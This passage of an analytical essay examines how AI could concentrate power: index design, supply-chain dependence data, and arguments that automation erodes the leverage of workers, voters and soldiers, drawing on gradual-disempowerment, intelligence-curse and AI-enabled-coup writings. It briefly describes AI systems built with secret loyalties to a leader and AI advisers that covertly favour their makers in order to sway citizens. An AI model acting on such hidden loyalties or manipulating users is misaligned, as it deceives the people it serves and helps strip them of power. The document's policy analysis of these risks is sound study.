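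Giving the parts of an index equal weight is also a judgement about how much each one matters. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes an index that rates AI producers on participation and accountability by averaging four equally weighted parts. Anyone who uses such an average accepts that a gain of 0.1 in one part makes up for a loss of 0.1 in another. If power were measured this way, a company that became better at persuading its users could keep the same score by making it easier for them to leave.

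The scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose each score is measured relative to the industry's leader, which gets 1. A new company then arrives with twice the old leader's influence, so every other company's influence score halves, leaving X with 0.1 and Y with 0.4. With equal weights, X overtakes Y by 0.50 to 0.40, although neither company has changed.

Some rankings don't depend on the weights. A company that scored 0.95 for outcome control and 0.85 for influence would rank above both X and Y whatever weights we chose. An index could report such cases and leave the other companies unranked, much as Oberman does with positions that are better for some goals and worse for others.

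### A profile of one relation

Another approach is to describe one relation at a time, without calculating a total. The following profile combines ideas from Emerson, Dahl and Harsanyi and is not a published index. Its figures describe the provider's power over the shop, and the example of influence is the provider's demand for the shop's sales records.

| What to find out | Provider and shop | Can researchers observe it today? |
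|---|---|---|
| The outcome at stake | Working customer service | Often, but only the shop can say how much it values it |
| The loss on withdrawal | 3 | Rarely, except after an outage or a dispute |
| The time to replace | Most of a year | Sometimes, when customers move or test a move |
| The reverse dependence | 1 | Partly, if the companies publish contracts and revenue |
| The change in behaviour caused | The chance of handing over the records rises from 10 to 90 per cent | Well for users in experiments, poorly for firms and states |
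| The cost of refusal | 3, if the provider would withdraw good service | Mainly when someone refuses in public |

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, provide much of what outsiders can learn about who deals with whom in the AI industry. They started with 36 developers of large models, searched Google month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, such as news articles and press releases. After filtering, the dataset contains 4,520 organizations and about 37,000 links, with each relationship counted once for every month in which it appears. The entries record, for example, that OpenAI has relied on Scale AI to produce and label training data, and that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

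The dataset has separate labels for one-sided dependency and influence, which keeps the two definitions of power distinct. But the labels describe what a document reports. It has no fields for how much an organization would lose if a supplier withdrew, how long replacing the supplier would take, or whether anyone changed the organization's behaviour.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen entries in the dataset against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found one that described an established relationship as proposed. This suggests that the dataset matches its sources fairly well, but press releases can be exaggerated, and private deals are missing.

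A customer can estimate more easily than an outsider what it would lose if a model were withdrawn and how long it would take to replace. The shop could send a tenth of its questions to a rival model for a month, count the mistakes and record how much work the move took. Few firms have a reason to publish such a test. Cursor's chief executive revealed how little of the company's traffic used OpenAI's models only after OpenAI announced it would withdraw them, when he had an interest in reassuring customers.

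Reverse dependence can be observed in unusual cases. The Department of War's contract was a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue, which anyone could calculate because both amounts were public. But those figures don't show what Anthropic could have earned by selling the same computing capacity to someone else.

Researchers can measure how chatbots change users' behaviour by randomly assigning thousands of people to different ones, but they can't rerun a negotiation between a shop and its provider. The next-best evidence might be internal documents that show what the shop's managers had planned before the provider made its demand. A court or competition authority can sometimes obtain such documents, but most researchers can't.

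The cost of refusal needs its own entry because it can differ greatly from the loss on withdrawal. For example, Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the government's wider response to the company's refusal could cost far more than losing the contract. Public disputes are also a biased sample, because a firm that expects refusal to be ruinous will usually give in before outsiders hear of the demand.

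Many profiles would therefore have gaps. Leaving these blank would be better than filling them with industry averages, which would let a company make its power look ordinary by keeping its contracts secret.

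## Would automation take away the power that people hold through their labour?

Most people have far more at stake in how much governments and employers need the population as a whole than in how much an AI provider needs one online shop. Governments and employers rely on people to work, fight wars, staff offices and pay taxes. Several writers fear that AI will end this need, and with it much of the power that ordinary people now have.

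### What counts as extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even if others resist. This is mainly a form of *power to*. A company that used robots to mine an uninhabited island would gain power in this sense without gaining power over anyone. Their definition of *extreme concentration*, by contrast, requires that one actor or a small group use AI to gain enough power to severely disempower most people. The new order must also become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it.

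Stead and Hobbs's account of how a small group could disempower the majority includes both outcome control and influence. A group that controlled what people read could influence their beliefs. If it ran AI infrastructure that governments and industries couldn't do without, it could dictate terms to them, using outcome control to gain influence. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires the group to use its power, so a group that could ruin everyone but left them alone would not meet it, even though everyone would still depend on its goodwill.

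To explain how such an order becomes entrenched, they look at what the powerful need from everyone else. Under what they call "human redundancy", ordinary people would lose power because they could no longer bargain with their labour, spending, military service or cooperation with government. They list "unitary leadership" separately. It would take power from the elite, because a ruler or chief executive would no longer need generals, senior officials or a board.

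*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, is about a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. No institution comes close to this today, so even a successful coup in a powerful country would be only a step towards it. The definition doesn't specify how the few came to decide everything. Everyone else might depend on them, or they might have persuaded everyone else to agree. The definition would still apply if they made everybody rich, because other people would have no say.

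### The argument from lost dependence

Much of the worry about human redundancy comes from an argument with five steps:

1. Employers and rulers need people to work, fight, administer and pay taxes.
2. People can withhold these things, at least if they act together. As Emerson's theory implies, this gives them power over anyone who would lose by it.
3. AI becomes able to do the same work at a similar or lower cost.
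4. Employers and rulers then lose less when people stop cooperating, so people have less power over them.
5. People still need incomes, public services and protection, so the power of employers and rulers over them does not fall in step.

Suppose a government gets outcomes worth 8 when people cooperate and 2 during a general strike, so its dependence on them is 6. If machines could keep most things running, a strike would leave it with 7, and its dependence would fall to 1. If the people's dependence on the government stays at 4, their advantage of 2 becomes a disadvantage of 3, although nobody has persuaded or threatened them. If they also lose their wages and live on state benefits, their dependence might rise to 6 and their disadvantage to 5.

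On this argument, people lose power when machines *could* replace them, even if they still have their jobs. In a 2023 survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers collectively forecast that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that all labour would not be automated until 2116. The argument implies that people would lose this power closer to the earlier date, though employers would still need time to install the machines.

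Unions normally deal with workers who could replace their members by recruiting them or persuading them not to take the jobs. Neither method works on machines, so automation could weaken unions as well as their individual members.

Being needed for their labour has never been enough to give people power. Slave owners depended heavily on slaves, but a single slave who refused to work did the owner little harm and risked terrible punishment, and owners worked hard to prevent slaves from acting together. The second step therefore holds only where people can organize and survive refusing to work. People who can't do so have less power to lose to automation.

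Partial automation can also give some workers more power. If a port automated everything except the pilots who guide ships in, the dockers could no longer stop trade by striking, but the pilots could close the whole port without having to coordinate with anyone else. Hadshar accepts that labour could become more valuable if tasks that only humans can do limit the rest of the economy, but thinks this might be temporary. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers' power was safe.

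The power that workers lose may go to the company that provides the AI rather than to their employer or government. For example, a ministry that replaced its tax inspectors with a rented model would depend less on inspectors and more on the model's provider.

### Three versions of the argument

Three works published in 2025 develop this argument differently. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, focuses on the incentives of governments and companies. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power.

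| | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose help is no longer needed? | Workers, officials, soldiers, and people who create and spread culture | Workers and the people who pay tax on wages | Soldiers, officials and technical staff |
| Who gains power? | Possibly AI systems, with no human in control | States, AI companies and owners of land, energy and chips | The group that seizes power |
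| Does anyone have to seek power? | No | No, but powerful actors follow their own interests | Yes |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit ways in which people keep institutions working for them. Explicit ways include voting, boycotts and strikes. People also have implicit influence because institutions that run on human labour and thought have to keep them alive, educated and fairly willing. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so much of what the economy produces is what people want, without anyone having to plan it. But consumers can spend mainly because they earn, so losing their wages would also take away their power as customers.

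They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Only the absolute kind necessarily leaves people with less of what they have now, but in both they would be less able to decide what happens next.

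According to Drago and Laine, powerful actors invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who stays in power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies) in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. This indicator is useful but covers only one kind of dependence, since a state could get all its money from AI and still need its citizens as soldiers.

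Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most concerned with this remaining need. They describe three dangers: a leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. None of these requires most people to have lost their jobs. A coup might succeed once AI could do enough military and administrative work, even if human teachers and nurses were still needed as much as before.

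Coups also show that an actor can depend on people's inaction. Hadshar notes that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because other forces did not stop them. AI could help plotters confuse or overpower those forces, so counting only the people needed to carry out a coup would understate how much power AI could take from everyone else.

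All three works assume that AI can replace much human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, finds that they commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while important tasks still needed people, the people doing them might keep their power, like the pilots at the port.

### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

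If rulers extended rights because they needed soldiers and workers, they might withdraw those rights when the need ends. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on this claim. The evidence about armies is fairly supportive. Many European countries extended the vote around major wars, and leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they gave political rights to the men who would serve. Wars were also expensive, and people who paid higher taxes could demand a say in return.

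The evidence about workers is harder to interpret. Industrial employers needed educated workers, and democracy spread during industrialization. But von Knebel points out that mass education would take decades to produce benefits, and that these would be spread across the economy. Any one factory owner therefore had little reason to give up political control to get it.

Fear of revolt may also have played a part. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but rebels needed NATO's air force to remove Muammar Gaddafi.

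Von Knebel's review mainly considers transitions to democracy that rulers started or assisted, and largely leaves out revolutions, so it is likely to find that rulers' interests mattered. It also separates the reasons democracies arose from the reasons they lasted, which include better economic performance and better use of information. A country might keep elections long after it stopped needing a mass army, because its people and officials had come to expect them. Von Knebel thinks AI could weaken the reasons democracies last too, for instance by helping autocrats process information centrally, which the Soviet Union did badly.

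### States that live on oil

A *rentier state* gets much of its income from selling a natural resource, such as oil, and little from taxing its citizens. Such states provide a rough test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's money. Kulveit et al. and Drago and Laine both use them as a model for governments that depend on AI revenue.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the connection in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's oil exports, as a share of national income, with how democratic it was. He allowed for other differences, including income and how democratic the state had been five years earlier. States that exported more oil tended to be more authoritarian, including outside the Middle East. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not.

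Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their people may not move into the kinds of education and work that tend to bring demands for democracy. The tax explanation is closest to the argument from lost dependence. The security explanation differs because spending on repression gives a ruler more power over people even if he needs them as much as before.

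Haber and Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. Suppose a country without oil scores 8 out of 10 for democracy, and one with oil scores 3. If the oil country also scored 3 before anyone found oil there, oil might explain none of the 5-point gap.

Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked 168 countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They also compared the development of resource-rich countries with that of similar countries without the resources. They found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

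Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long history combines two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and began to collect the profit themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since those nationalizations.

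If they are right, it matters who collects the revenue. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A government elsewhere could lose wage taxes to automation without being able to tax the profits abroad. It might still need its people's money, but they would have less for it to tax. Rentier states are a better model for the few governments that could tax the AI companies.

Another explanation for authoritarian oil states is based on how easily wealth can be moved, rather than on labour. According to research that von Knebel reviews, wealthy people have less to fear from democracy if they can move their money abroad when voters raise taxes. Nobody can move an oil well, so those who control it have more reason to keep voters out of power. AI is a mixed case, because a company can quickly copy a model to another country but can't quickly move a data centre.

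Authoritarian oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences partly to threats of revolt, which led some rulers to buy off their people with public services. People can still have power over a ruler who doesn't need their labour if they can threaten his rule.

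Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, but it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found any. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where vast mineral wealth has done little for most people. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. The criticism is fair and resembles Haber and Menaldo's objection to comparing oil states with others.

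The comparison with oil revenue may also understate what AI could do. Oil states still need engineers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI might replace these workers as well as the taxpayers.

### Votes, property and law

People without jobs still have votes, which politicians want. A president who needs 50 per cent of the vote depends as much on a retired miner as on a working surgeon. But a president who loses can stay in office if soldiers, police officers and officials keep obeying him. Voters' power therefore rests partly on other people's labour, and it could disappear if AI systems did that work and obeyed the president even after he lost.

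The people who build AI systems could prevent this. Hadshar supports a proposal to train AI to follow the law, so that it would refuse to serve a president who had lost an election and human soldiers would no longer have to. People would then depend on how the AI was designed and on whoever could retrain it.

Income from property could also replace wages. Two people who each get $20,000 a year without working, one from shares in AI companies and the other from a state benefit, can buy the same things, but the government can cut the benefit more easily than it can take the shares. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution may give the state leverage over people whose taxes used to give them leverage over the state. They call this shifting the burden, because people who can no longer rely on the economy to serve their interests must rely on the state instead.

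Owning shares would make people less dependent on benefits, but they would still need courts to enforce their rights as owners. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it belongs to the state, and no citizen can withdraw a portion of it. The fund serves the population because voters and institutions can already hold the government to account, so the fund can't be the source of that ability.

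Revolt is a harsher alternative, and AI surveillance could make it harder to organize. However, von Knebel mentions a prediction that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Rulers might then have good reason to placate the public, but so many weapons would also endanger the public.

Votes, laws and threats of revolt all work because someone powerful would lose something by ignoring people. In this sense, they rest on the powerful depending on people, though not necessarily for their labour. A benevolent dictator, like Pettit's kindly master, might treat people well without needing them, but Hadshar would still regard those people as politically disempowered.

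### Bargaining over data

Even if AI companies need few workers, they may still need what people write, draw and discover. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others negotiate jointly over how companies use this information. Trusted organizations would represent them and could ask for payment, reports on that use, or limits on what companies build with the information.

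The problem Vincent and colleagues want to solve is that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition tends to push its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Companies that can collect and process it on a huge scale then capture most of its value. The researchers fear that other people would stop producing new information and that power would concentrate further.

Suppose a new model is worth 100 to its developer if it can train on fresh articles from 1,000 local newspapers. It is worth 99.99 if one newspaper refuses and 80 if they all do. A newspaper negotiating alone can demand at most 0.01, so separate deals would bring in no more than 10 in total. By negotiating together, the newspapers could demand up to 20.

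This is a union's strategy applied to data instead of working hours, and it has similar weaknesses. Each newspaper would be tempted to sell separately once the others had raised the price. The agreement might count as a cartel under competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or expand what the law allows. Newspapers also can't retrieve articles that a company has already copied, so they can only withhold new ones.

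The newspapers' power would also shrink if developers learned to train good models on text that other models had written. Bargaining over data would then fail, as a strike does when machines can replace the strikers. Until then, such bargaining could protect people who produce scarce information, but it offers less to a bus driver whose data resemble everyone else's.

### Influence during the change

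The argument from lost dependence explains why people might become unable to stop a small group from ruling them, but not why they would let the change happen while employers and governments still needed them. Hadshar suggests several reasons, under the heading of epistemic interference. Companies might develop AI in secret, events might move too fast for most people to follow, and those with the best AI might use it to persuade legislators. People might also rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, because someone trained them to or because nobody had checked.

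The persuasion experiments make some of this plausible, although most of the opinion change they measured wore off within months. A temporary effect might be enough, because if campaigners could delay a strike or a law for long enough, the workers might no longer have the power to try again.

Influence also affects whether people can use the power they have. Suppose a million officials could stop an illegal order by refusing it together, but each will refuse only if she expects most of the others to do so. A ruler could get the order carried out by making them doubt that the others would refuse, even though the government would need them as much as before and every one of them might privately oppose the order.

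Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea of dependence to culture. They argue that ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear. AI systems that wrote, selected and repeated ideas could remove this limit. Their early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now slip into similar behaviour with little prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating. It also wasn't influence in the strict sense, because nobody seems to have intended other models to copy the character.

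Hadshar's fictional scenario offers a clearer case. In the 2030s, the US president proposes to block a merger between the two leading AI companies. Economic models that run on one company's technology predict disaster if he does, and the proposal fails. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about it, the advisers argue that the merger is in the national interest. The citizens could ignore this advice without penalty, and in 2032 they still elect the government. They raise no objection because they believe the advice.
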